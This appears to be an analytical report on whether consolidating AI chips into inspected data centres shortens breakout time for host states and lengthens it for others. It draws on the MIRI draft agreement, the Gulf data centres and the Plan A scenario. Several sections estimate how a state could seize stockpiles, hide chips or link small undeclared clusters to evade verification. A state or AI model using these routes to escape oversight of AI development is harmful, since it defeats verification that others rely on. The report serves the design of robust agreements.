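# Does consolidating AI compute shorten or lengthen breakout time for host and non-host states?

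## What are compute consolidation and breakout time?

Compute consolidation means gathering AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run AI models, into declared data centres where inspectors can check what the owners run on them. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI depend on it, because a state that wants to build a forbidden model in secret first needs unmonitored chips. Consolidation makes those scarce, but it doesn't make chips scarce overall. The consolidated chips still work, and the state whose territory they are in may later decide to seize them.

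Suppose a state has signed such an agreement and hosts one large data centre under it, about as big as the one Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware, estimates that site's computing power as equivalent to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its power capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts. The government expels the foreign inspectors, posts soldiers at the gate and orders its engineers to start a training run that the agreement forbids. Other governments would almost certainly notice, but they could have little time to respond, since the chips already have power, cooling and a network, and the run might finish within weeks. A state that hosts no such data centre and tries to do the same with smuggled chips in a disguised warehouse would need much longer, but other governments might also take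 much longer to find out.

Breakout time is how long a state takes to complete a prohibited training run after deciding to break an agreement. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the 2015 deal with Iran made it familiar. Consolidating compute may well shorten breakout time for the state that hosts the data centre and lengthen it for non-host states.

As of December 2026, no agreement of this kind is in force, and nobody has observed a compute breakout. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would open a dialogue on superintelligence by November. In November, by the US Treasury Secretary's account, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written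 statement after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Proposals for American law go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes an outline from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor, and a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI. But Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the midterm elections, still treats an AI treaty with China as something Washington may or may not ever seek.

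### Why chips are the thing to count

Training a frontier model takes algorithms, data, skilled people and a lot of computation. Inspectors can do little about the first three. Code fits on a memory stick, and even MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement says that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Berkeley nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction.) Chips are easier to monitor because they are bulky and expensive and have a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

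*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft published by MIRI's Technical Governance Team in November 2025, remains the fullest text of its kind. The team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training instead. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which equals the number of chips times the operations each chip performs per second times the seconds it spends on the run. A limit on the chips a state can run unobserved therefore also limits how large a model it can train unobserved in a given time.

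Scher and colleagues compare different chips using the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which they set at 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. This measure is a little crude because memory and networking also affect what a cluster can train, so the draft counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

### What the draft agreement would require

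The draft would ban any training run above 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect would be capped at 1e23 FLOP. The 1e24 limit is slightly below the 2025 frontier. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3e24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

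Article V would require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a facility declared to an international technical body. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into such facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

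The 16-H100 threshold for declaring a cluster is based on the training thresholds. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in a faster 8-bit format would reach 1e22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 1e24 FLOP, the level at which training is banned, in two years. A violator could therefore barely reach the banned level with a single cluster too small to declare. A run of 5e26 FLOP, about the size of the largest publicly known, would take the same chips a thousand years (extrapolated here from the paper's figures). To train at that scale, a violator would have to link many small clusters, which the draft also forbids, or hide a large one.

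Under consolidation, owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and work on them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, so long as inspectors had access. The biggest stockpiles, which are the ones most worth seizing, already exist, and the agreement would put inspectors in them. A fair comparison of breakout times therefore has to consider what a host state could have done with the same data centres without inspectors.

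Scher and colleagues give two reasons for consolidating chips. The first is that inspectors cannot verify how chips are used if they cannot find them. With today's hardware, Scher and colleagues see no workable alternative to consolidation except destroying the chips. Security features built into the chips might one day allow remote monitoring, and Scher and colleagues consider two to five years the most relevant estimate of the development time. The second reason concerns breakout. Chips in known places are easier to watch and disable, and a state that expects to lose its data centre has less to gain from misusing it.

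They also acknowledge that as long as working chips exist, a state that decides to break the agreement might be able to move quickly and leave others little time to stop it. If the world scrapped its chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They still choose to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough. That is a judgement about how fast other states would respond, which the draft does not estimate in days or months. MIRI explains that a party wishing to leave must give 12 months' notice, during which the other parties may take steps to make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. But a government that throws out the inspectors has no reason to wait out the year, so the notice period would not give other states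 the time they need.

### One host or many

A host state has a consolidated stockpile of AI chips on its territory, whoever owns them, and a non-host state has no such stockpile.

The MIRI draft calls for national consolidation, in which each party consolidates the chips within its own jurisdiction. The United States, China and any other state with big data centres would each host a large inspected stockpile, while many states would host little or nothing. Pooled consolidation would put the chips of many states in one state. The draft does not call for pooling, but it allows a gradual shift toward it, because sales and transfers of chips between parties carry a presumption of approval.

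Suppose ten states have 100,000 H100-equivalents each. With national consolidation, any of the ten could seize 100,000, and the other nine would still have their own stockpiles. With pooling, the host state could seize a million, and the other nine would have only whatever small clusters the agreement had left them. If nothing else slowed the host, its training would take a tenth of the time it would with 100,000. Each chip a contributor sends to the host lengthens the contributor's breakout time and shortens the host's, so pooling requires either far more trust in one government or a way to disable the site that this government cannot block.

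The state that hosts AI chips may not be the home state of the company that owns them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of that computing power may be abroad, where legal ownership would do little to stop the host state from seizing the chips by force.

### Breakout time against response time

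Breakout time has two parts. Assembly covers everything before the run begins: getting hold of chips, power and networking, and finding people and code to make them work together. Training is the run itself. On the other side stands response time, which has three parts. Other states must detect the violation, decide what to do about it, and then act in a way that really stops the run. A protest note does not count as action in this sense. Subtracting response time from breakout time gives the response margin:

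response margin = (assembly + training) − (detection + decision + action)

If the margin is positive, other states can stop the run before it ends. If it is negative, the violator finishes first.

Breakout time and detection time both start at the decision to break the agreement. A host state planning an overt seizure might spend six months secretly writing training code and picking loyal engineers before it expels anyone. Those months lengthen its breakout time, but if nobody notices the preparations, they lengthen detection time equally. Other states then have only the time after the expulsion to respond, and careful preparation can make that very short. A host state's breakout time alone can therefore make the situation look safer than it is.

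A long breakout time can also mislead when a project is covert, as a second set of invented figures, all in days, shows.

| | Overt seizure by a host | Covert project by a non-host |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly + training | 20 + 40 = 60 | 600 + 300 = 900 |
| Detection + decision + action | 1 + 20 + 9 = 30 | 880 + 40 + 20 = 940 |
| Response margin | +30 | −40 |

The covert project succeeds even though it takes fifteen times as long. The host in the first column would also succeed if governments argued for two months before acting. None of these quantities is well known. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists some 400 research questions, and the unanswered ones include how long an actor would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI capability.

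An agreement can enlarge the response margin and still give states a stronger reason to move first. Suppose other states could reliably destroy a host's data centre within a week of a seizure. The margin would be comfortable, but a nervous host might want to move before its rivals had their plans ready, and nervous rivals might want to strike on a rumour. In the rest of this report, an arrangement is stabilizing if it enlarges the response margin and gives no state a stronger reason to move first. Meeting only one of these conditions leaves open whether an arrangement is stabilizing.

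### The reference run

Scher and colleagues define breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop the attempt. Nobody knows how much computation that would take, so this report uses the completion of a 5e26 FLOP training run as the endpoint for its calculations. That is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It was the largest published estimate when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited it that September, and Epoch AI's overview of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run a year later. The run is 500 times as large as the largest that the MIRI draft would allow.

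The number is uncertain because Epoch AI derives it, along with a figure of 246 million H100-hours, largely from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* makes clear that Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only the final run, excluding the experiments that precede it. A state without a tested recipe would also need compute for some of those experiments.

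The reference run of 5e26 FLOP is probably also out of date. Neither Epoch AI nor the developers appear to have published a training compute figure for the strongest closed models of 2026. A forum essay, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 used 1.3e27 FLOP, which would be 2.6 times the reference run. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a run one year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5e27 FLOP. A run five times as large takes five times as long on the same chips, so using 5e26 FLOP tends to understate how long a violator would need to train a model that matches the newest ones.

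Reaching this threshold would not be a catastrophe in itself either. Grok 4 has been on the market since 2025 without causing one. The reference run is useful because its size is known and someone has already done it, so we can compare how long a host state, a smuggler and a state with scattered chips would each take to complete it.

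## How long would a host state need after seizing the stockpile?

With a million H100-equivalents, a host state could finish the reference run of 5e26 FLOP about two weeks after starting it. It is much harder to say how soon the state could start, because nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long a government would need to begin using a seized data centre. The steps are fairly clear, though, and a government could complete some of them in secret before expelling inspectors.

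### From the gate to the start of training

The host first needs physical control of the site. Soldiers could probably take a data centre within hours, since private guards and foreign inspectors are unlikely to fight an army.

The host state then needs technicians to keep the building and machines running, and engineers to manage the training. Parts fail constantly in a cluster of this size, so somebody has to replace them and restart the run from its last saved copy. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A government could choose and brief a team in secret, although each extra recruit makes a leak more likely.

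The host would next need administrative access, meaning the accounts, keys and management software that determine who can start a job on the chips. If a state-owned company already runs the data centre, the host has this access on the day of the seizure. A foreign operator may refuse to hand it over or shut the host out from abroad. Hardware locks could add to the delay. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) catalogues proposals for chips that need a licence to keep working, for limits on the bandwidth between chips and for kill switches. The delay from such safeguards would depend on how well engineers build them, and most chips in use today have only limited security features.

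The chips also need uninterrupted power and cooling. A host government usually controls the grid or can give orders to whoever does, so electricity supply should rarely delay it. Damage is a bigger worry. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain in March 2026, and in September Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* described Amazon's cloud services in the region as still disrupted. A host at peace might make repairs faster than Amazon did in a war zone, but serious damage during the takeover could still delay it for longer than the training run would take.

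The time needed for networking depends on what the site was for. Chips constantly exchange results during training, so a training cluster needs much faster links than machines that answer users' questions separately. A data centre built for training already has these links. One that has taken in small clusters from many owners under a consolidation agreement might contain several kinds of chip in separate halls, with no common network. The host could have a million H100-equivalents on its register and still be unable to use them all in one training run. It could plan the new network and buy cables and switches in advance, but it couldn't install them in front of inspectors without a plausible reason.

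Data and training code are the easiest things to prepare in secret, since both fit on ordinary drives. The host's engineers could also get some practice from the smaller runs that the MIRI draft permits, although inspectors would see all the code and data for the larger of these. But some faults appear only when a run uses the whole cluster, and the host would discover them after the seizure, while other governments were already deciding how to respond.

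### How long the run takes

Once everything works, the length of the run follows from a short formula:

training time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so in practice they achieve only a share of their peak speed, called utilization. If we round the speed of an H100-equivalent up slightly to 1e15 FLOP per second and assume 40 per cent utilization, a stockpile of 100,000 chips performs 100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 = 4e19 FLOP per second. A run of 5e26 FLOP would then take 5e26 / 4e19 = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. The table repeats the calculation for other stockpiles and other runs, including one ten times as large as the reference run. The 700,000-chip row corresponds roughly to the New Carlisle data centre.

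| H100-equivalents | Draft limit (1e24 FLOP) | Reference run (5e26 FLOP) | Ten times larger (5e27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 4 years |
| 700,000 | 1 hour | 21 days | 207 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 14.5 days | 145 days |

These times are illustrative, and the true times could be shorter. Scher and colleagues assume an 8-bit format and 50 per cent utilization, which would make each chip about two and a half times as fast and let 100,000 chips finish the reference run in about 59 days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which would take 103 days on the same stockpile. A team new to the cluster might achieve less than 40 per cent utilization, and at 20 per cent it would need 290 days.

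With 100,000 chips, the host would pass the draft's 1e24 limit in 7 hours, so other governments would have little chance to intervene before then. That may not matter much, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms. Other states would have the following weeks to act, as the run grows to hundreds of times the limit.

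The right-hand column may be more realistic for a host that wants to match the newest models. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest training runs would reach 5e27 FLOP around December 2026. A host with a million H100-equivalents would need nearly five months to match that, and one with 100,000 would still be training long after its chips were obsolete.

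The table also leaves out failed full-size runs and the smaller runs engineers first use to test designs and data mixtures. Brookings reports that continuing research and development, together with running finished models, appears to take a growing share of AI infrastructure spending, though it warns that reliable figures are hard to find. If a host had to use as much compute on experiments after the seizure as on the final run, every time in the table would double. A host with a training recipe that had already worked at this scale could skip most of the experiments, and one that started from an existing model's weights could also skip part of the training.

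*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the whole contest between a leading country and a follower instead of a single run. In its main example, the follower is six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. With as much compute as the leader, it takes 4.4 months. The example assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research, and Gan doesn't offer the figures as estimates for real countries. They illustrate that more chips can save a lagging state months, but that catching up can still take much longer than the two weeks needed for a million-chip run.

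### Running, switched off or in storage

An agreement could let the chips keep running permitted tasks, have them switched off in place, or have their owners move them to a warehouse. The host's assembly time would be very different in each case.

A running data centre is the quickest to seize because everything is already in place. The host stops the existing jobs and loads its own, which could take only days if the operator cooperates and the site was built for training.

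Koopmanschap and Barten describe a procedure in which the operator powers down the chips when inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing, and the inspectors continuously verify that they stay off. As a last resort, the operator can shut down a whole facility from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable, but they assess only technical feasibility and leave sovereignty aside. After a seizure, the host's staff would control the shutdown point. They would have to restore power and cooling, test the machines and replace failed parts, but the chips would still be in their racks with the cables attached.

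If the chips are in storage, the host has to find somewhere to run them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre and about 4 months as the fastest completed build of any frontier facility. A million H100-equivalents would need a gigawatt or more, so 12 months is the better guide.

The next table compares these cases for a million H100-equivalents and a host with its team and code ready. The 10-day and 30-day figures are invented. The 365-day figure is based on the host matching the fastest planned build and installing the chips as it goes.

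| Condition of the chips | Days before training | Days of training | Days after the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 10 | 14.5 | about 25 |
| Switched off in place | 30 | 14.5 | about 45 |
| In storage, no data centre ready | 365 | 14.5 | about 380 |

Consolidation therefore saves the host assembly time only if the chips are running or switched off in place. If they are in storage, the host doesn't have to collect them but must still build a data centre, as a state with scattered chips would. Storage would delay the host much less if the empty data centre were nearby with its power and network intact, since the host could move the chips back in. Negotiators who wanted a long delay would have to deal with the building as well as the chips, or store the chips in another country. The MIRI draft treats surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction,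 which keeps a warehouse under inspection but doesn't make the chips less useful to a host that seizes them.

### Whose chips they are

Some hosts, such as the United States and China, own and operate the chips on their territory, directly or through their own companies. Their governments would give orders to firms that are subject to their laws and whose staff live in the country and may have trained frontier models before. Staff might refuse or resign, and courts might object, but these hosts already have most of the access and skill that a training run requires.

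A state that hosts foreign-owned chips controls the land, the roads and usually the power, while the foreign company may control the software and employ the engineers. Covington's *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025) explains that most developments in the Gulf rest on long-term land-use rights, so the foreign company usually doesn't own the land under its data centre. A takeover could begin with regulation rather than soldiers. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a host state may change its rules on energy, data or national security after they have committed their money and can no longer move the asset. A government might use such rules to put its own staff into the control room some time before it broke an agreement, and other states could find it hard to tell this from ordinary regulation.

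Gulf governments have proposed "digital embassies", which would keep a foreign owner's data and systems under the owner's national law wherever the machines are (CSIS, *If Compute is the New Oil*). This would make a seizure more clearly illegal, but it wouldn't physically stop soldiers from carrying it out. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* similarly criticizes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American–Chinese pause, for treating host countries as convenient locations rather than sovereign actors with purposes of their own.

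### The Gulf campuses

The big American-linked data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia are the nearest real case, because they place many valuable chips in states that didn't design them and don't own all of them. The data centres aren't part of any agreement to limit AI, and the think tanks that study them worry more about smuggling to China, theft and lost American influence than about a forbidden training run.

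In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. In October 2026, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the cluster's first 200 megawatts were almost finished, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found it unclear how far the work had got.

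*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares control of four Gulf projects. Microsoft operates its own cloud inside data centres owned by G42, and can seek arbitration in London under a binding agreement between the two companies. At Stargate UAE, G42 owns the facilities and American firms are expected to operate the main AI systems, but as of October 2025 there was no comparable agreement. Amazon is to run the cloud in a Saudi "AI Zone", where the owner of the buildings has not been disclosed. In another Saudi project, state-owned Humain is to own and operate everything, including the Nvidia chips. Chavez warns that, without clear legal arrangements, a host's sovereignty over the physical assets may in the end override American influence.

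A host state could seize the Humain project in the fewest steps, because its own company would already have administrative access. Seizing the compute under the Microsoft arrangement would take more steps, because Microsoft could withdraw its staff and software. Arbitrators in London could award damages, but probably not before a run lasting a few weeks had finished.

Brookings says a host government may also have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations. It says the risk depends on whether an American or a foreign company operates the site, what the company runs there, and how closely the host's interests match Washington's. The paper is a scoping study for a longer project and doesn't estimate how likely a seizure is or how long one would take.

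The most direct comment on seizure is in the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). It says that a state could always pool its chips to build one massive model, but that nationalizing and combining existing data centres "would not be straightforward". It recommends dividing the chips among several companies to reduce the risk. It doesn't spell out the obstacles, but the state would have to obtain several sets of credentials, combine several networks and persuade several groups of engineers. It also recommends limiting the total number of chips, since a determined government might overcome these obstacles.

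A host could finish a training run much sooner by seizing foreign-owned chips as well as using its own. Chavez cites reports of a preliminary deal, under discussion in 2025, to send the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for American firms operating there. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rate one such chip, the GB200, at about 2.5 H100s. If that ratio holds for the rest, G42's yearly share equals 250,000 H100-equivalents and could complete the reference run in 58 days at 40 per cent utilization. All 500,000 chips could complete it in under 12 days if the government could link them into one cluster.

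Deliveries have been much smaller so far. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, and only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026. That month, however, the department lifted its restrictions on selling advanced chips to the UAE, along with the security conditions it had attached to earlier licences. G42 may now buy as many as it can afford, so the UAE could become a host that owns and operates a large stockpile. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned. That would give Washington more oversight, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

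A shortage of skilled workers may be the tighter limit. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, against nearly 70 per cent in the United States. Many of the foreign workers could leave after a seizure, or refuse to work on the training run. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy caution that chips alone don't guarantee a competitive model.

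The war with Iran may also lead the UAE to split the stockpile among more sites. Four of Reuters' sources expect the country to replace the single 5-gigawatt campus with a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground, though G42 says the project is progressing as planned. The National notes that large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Spreading them out would therefore make a run across the whole stockpile slower or harder to arrange, even though every site would still be in the UAE.

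Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy regard the threat of withholding future export licences as Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years. That threat might well deter a government that hopes to stay in the AI business for decades. To use it against the UAE, Washington would first have to restore the controls it lifted in July. Even then, the chips already in place could keep working for years, while G42's planned yearly share would need only about two months to complete the reference run.

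## How long would a non-host state need once chips are consolidated?

A non-host state would spend most of its breakout time getting chips. With 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent utilization, it could finish the reference training run of 5e26 FLOP in about 29 days. But if consolidation works as intended, a state without a stockpile would have far fewer chips than that. It would have to use chips that nobody declared when the agreement began, divert new ones as they leave the factory, build its own factory, or link many clusters that are each small enough to be legal.

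### Chips that nobody declared

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of how Plan A might unfold. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and count the world's chips. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction, so its figures describe how a well-run agreement might go.

In the count described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than about 2,800, or 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Investigators still can't trace about 1 per cent of the computing power sold, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners took chips out of service. Satellite images later show half of this in data centres,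 and the two governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the rest.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, is slightly less optimistic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he estimates that 98.5 per cent of existing chips can be traced. He applies this figure first to all chips and later only to China's, and the remaining 1.5 per cent would be many more chips in the first case.

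The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing power China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The 80 per cent confidence interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. The scenario itself assumes a smaller covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

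These percentages are all small, but whether a state can complete a training run depends on how many chips it has and for how long, not on their share of the world's total. The next table shows how much the size of that total matters.

| H100-equivalents worldwide | Share hidden | Number hidden | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.5% | 300,000 | 48 days |
| 200 million | 1.5% | 3 million | 5 days |
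| 200 million | 0.25% | 500,000 | 29 days |
| 200 million | 0.005% | 10,000 | 4 years |

The third row is the scenario's covert project. The second applies Alexander's 1.5 per cent to the same world total, and the other two are invented. To keep every state at least a year away from finishing the reference run, inspectors would have to leave each with fewer than about 40,000 hidden H100-equivalents, or 0.02 per cent of a world total of 200 million. Because this limit is a fixed number of chips, missing 1.5 per cent becomes more dangerous as the world builds more of them.

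The table assumes one government holds all the hidden chips and runs them as a single cluster. Untraced chips would more likely be scattered among smugglers' customers in many countries, and some would be broken or obsolete. A government would have to find and buy them before it could use them. At the New Carlisle data centre's ratio of power to computing, 500,000 H100-equivalents would also need about 0.8 gigawatts, which would be hard to draw in secret.

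### Why half a million chips might still take a decade

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A decade is more than a hundred times as long as 29 days.

The two figures have different endpoints. In 29 days, the covert project could complete one training run as large as the frontier runs of mid-2025. To gain a decisive advantage in the 2030s, it would have to overtake rivals that had kept advancing. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2020, a frontier run at the start of 2029 would take about 1.4e29 FLOP, 280 times the reference run. The project's 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 22 years to complete it. The trend may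 well break before then. Still, a delay of more than a decade is plausible based on computing power alone, as long as frontier runs keep growing.

In the scenario, the covert project falls further behind each year. Hamamoto reports that the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034. If the covert project still had 500,000, its share of the world's total would have fallen from one in 400 to one in 120,000. It might have fewer, because Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that AI chips last only three to five years. A project that ran for a decade would have to replace its hardware two or three times, and each replacement would risk detection.

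Research also takes computing power. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, which is 200 times the covert project's total. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, conclude that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. It would get some help from them, though, because Plan A makes almost all AI research public and a secret team could read it. Partly for this reason, the plan tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, which can leak to a covert project, and to let progress come instead from bigger declared data centres, which inspectors can see.

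Secrecy would also slow the project down. The project couldn't recruit openly or order spare parts under its own name, and it might have to abandon a site that attracted attention. In one variation on the scenario, a Chinese project hidden under a hydroelectric dam probably fails. A member of the team that wrote the scenario thinks other states would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. The team is more confident about 2040, by which time it expects lie detectors and better verification technology to have ruled out covert projects.

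The decade therefore depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. Plan A lets the declared data centres grow and train better models, so a covert project has to catch up with models that keep improving. The MIRI draft would limit everyone else to 1e24 FLOP, which 500,000 hidden chips could pass in about an hour and a half. Within a month, they could complete a run 500 times as large as the agreement allowed. Nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, but the covert project would no longer have to catch up with anyone. Plan A has a milder version of the same problem, because it pauses AI at the level of top human experts from 2035, which would give a covert project several years to catch up with models that had stopped improving.

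### Diverting new chips or making them

A state that did not hide chips before the agreement could try to obtain new ones afterwards. Under Plan A, the few companies that design and make AI chips may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors in the factories check that new chips go to monitored data centres. For each shipment, the state would have to deceive or bribe people at several points in a short supply chain.

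The supplement's estimate for China covers diversion in the year before the deal, when no auditors are in place. No comparable estimate seems to have been published for diversion under full monitoring, but the amount diverted would probably be much smaller. If a state diverted 1,000 H100-equivalents a month, for example, it would need more than three years to collect the 40,000 that could finish the reference run in a year, and by then its first chips would be wearing out.

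A state could avoid the auditors by building its own chip factory, but this is probably the slowest route. It would need lithography machines, which print the circuits on the silicon, and only ASML makes the kind that the most advanced chips require. China is struggling to make enough chips without them. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* puts Huawei's expected capacity at 750,000 chips this year, shared among all of China's AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, expects the shortage to last at least three more years and calls it "basically unsolvable" for now.

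A chip supply too small for China's whole AI industry could still be enough for one forbidden run. If each chip were as fast as Huawei's 910C, about 0.6 of an H100, a year's production would come to about 450,000 H100-equivalents. A tenth of that could complete the reference run in ten and a half months. However, China would be a host state under any likely agreement, and it has spent years and a great deal of money on its chip industry, so a true non-host would start with much less.

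Barnett and Scher list the time a non-host state would need as an unanswered question. The closest published figure is Scher and colleagues' estimate that rebuilding the industry would take a decade or more if the world scrapped both its chips and its factories. A single state might be faster because it could copy existing designs and hire experienced engineers, or slower because it would have to work without foreign suppliers. Either way, an advanced chip factory would take years to build, which would give other states time to notice.

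### Linking many small clusters

The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them. An H100 performs about 1.98e15 operations per second in an 8-bit format, so 16 of them at 50 per cent utilization perform 16 × 1.98e15 × 0.5 = 1.58e16. At that speed, a single small cluster would reach the level at which the ban begins after:

1e24 ÷ 1.58e16 = 63 million seconds, or 2 years

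A violator could go much further by linking many of these clusters. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were working together.

Engineers used to consider ordinary internet connections far too slow for training a model across separate clusters, because the chips in a normal training run exchange results after every step. Newer methods let each cluster train its own copy of the model for many steps before sending the others a compressed summary of the changes. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study for MIRI, Rahman (2026) estimates how far a well-funded violator could get with these methods. Rahman assumes clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents, connections of 100 megabits per second, about two years of training, and a regulator actively looking for the network.

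| Size of run (FLOP) | For comparison | Clusters | Hardware cost | Size of an equally good centralized run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | MIRI draft's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3e24 |
| 1e25 | EU AI Act's threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4e24 |
| 3.8e25 | Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2e25 |
| 6.6e25 | GPT-5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9e25 |
| 1e26 | California's threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1e25 |

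A violator could thus break the draft's main limit with hardware that costs less than many houses in San Francisco. Matching the frontier would be much harder. Small clusters can't hold a large model, so the violator has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. The last column adjusts for this. Going from the fourth row to the fifth costs another $1.5 billion and improves the result only about as much as making a centralized run 10 per cent larger.

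Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as today's frontier models, but this seems too strong given the study's own figures. The best result in the table is equivalent to a centralized run of 2.1e25 FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023. Rahman considers the adjustment behind this figure too harsh for moderately overtrained models, but the largest runs in the table are overtrained far more than that. The reference run is five times larger again and would take about 23,500 small clusters and $19 billion, even if efficiency stopped falling.

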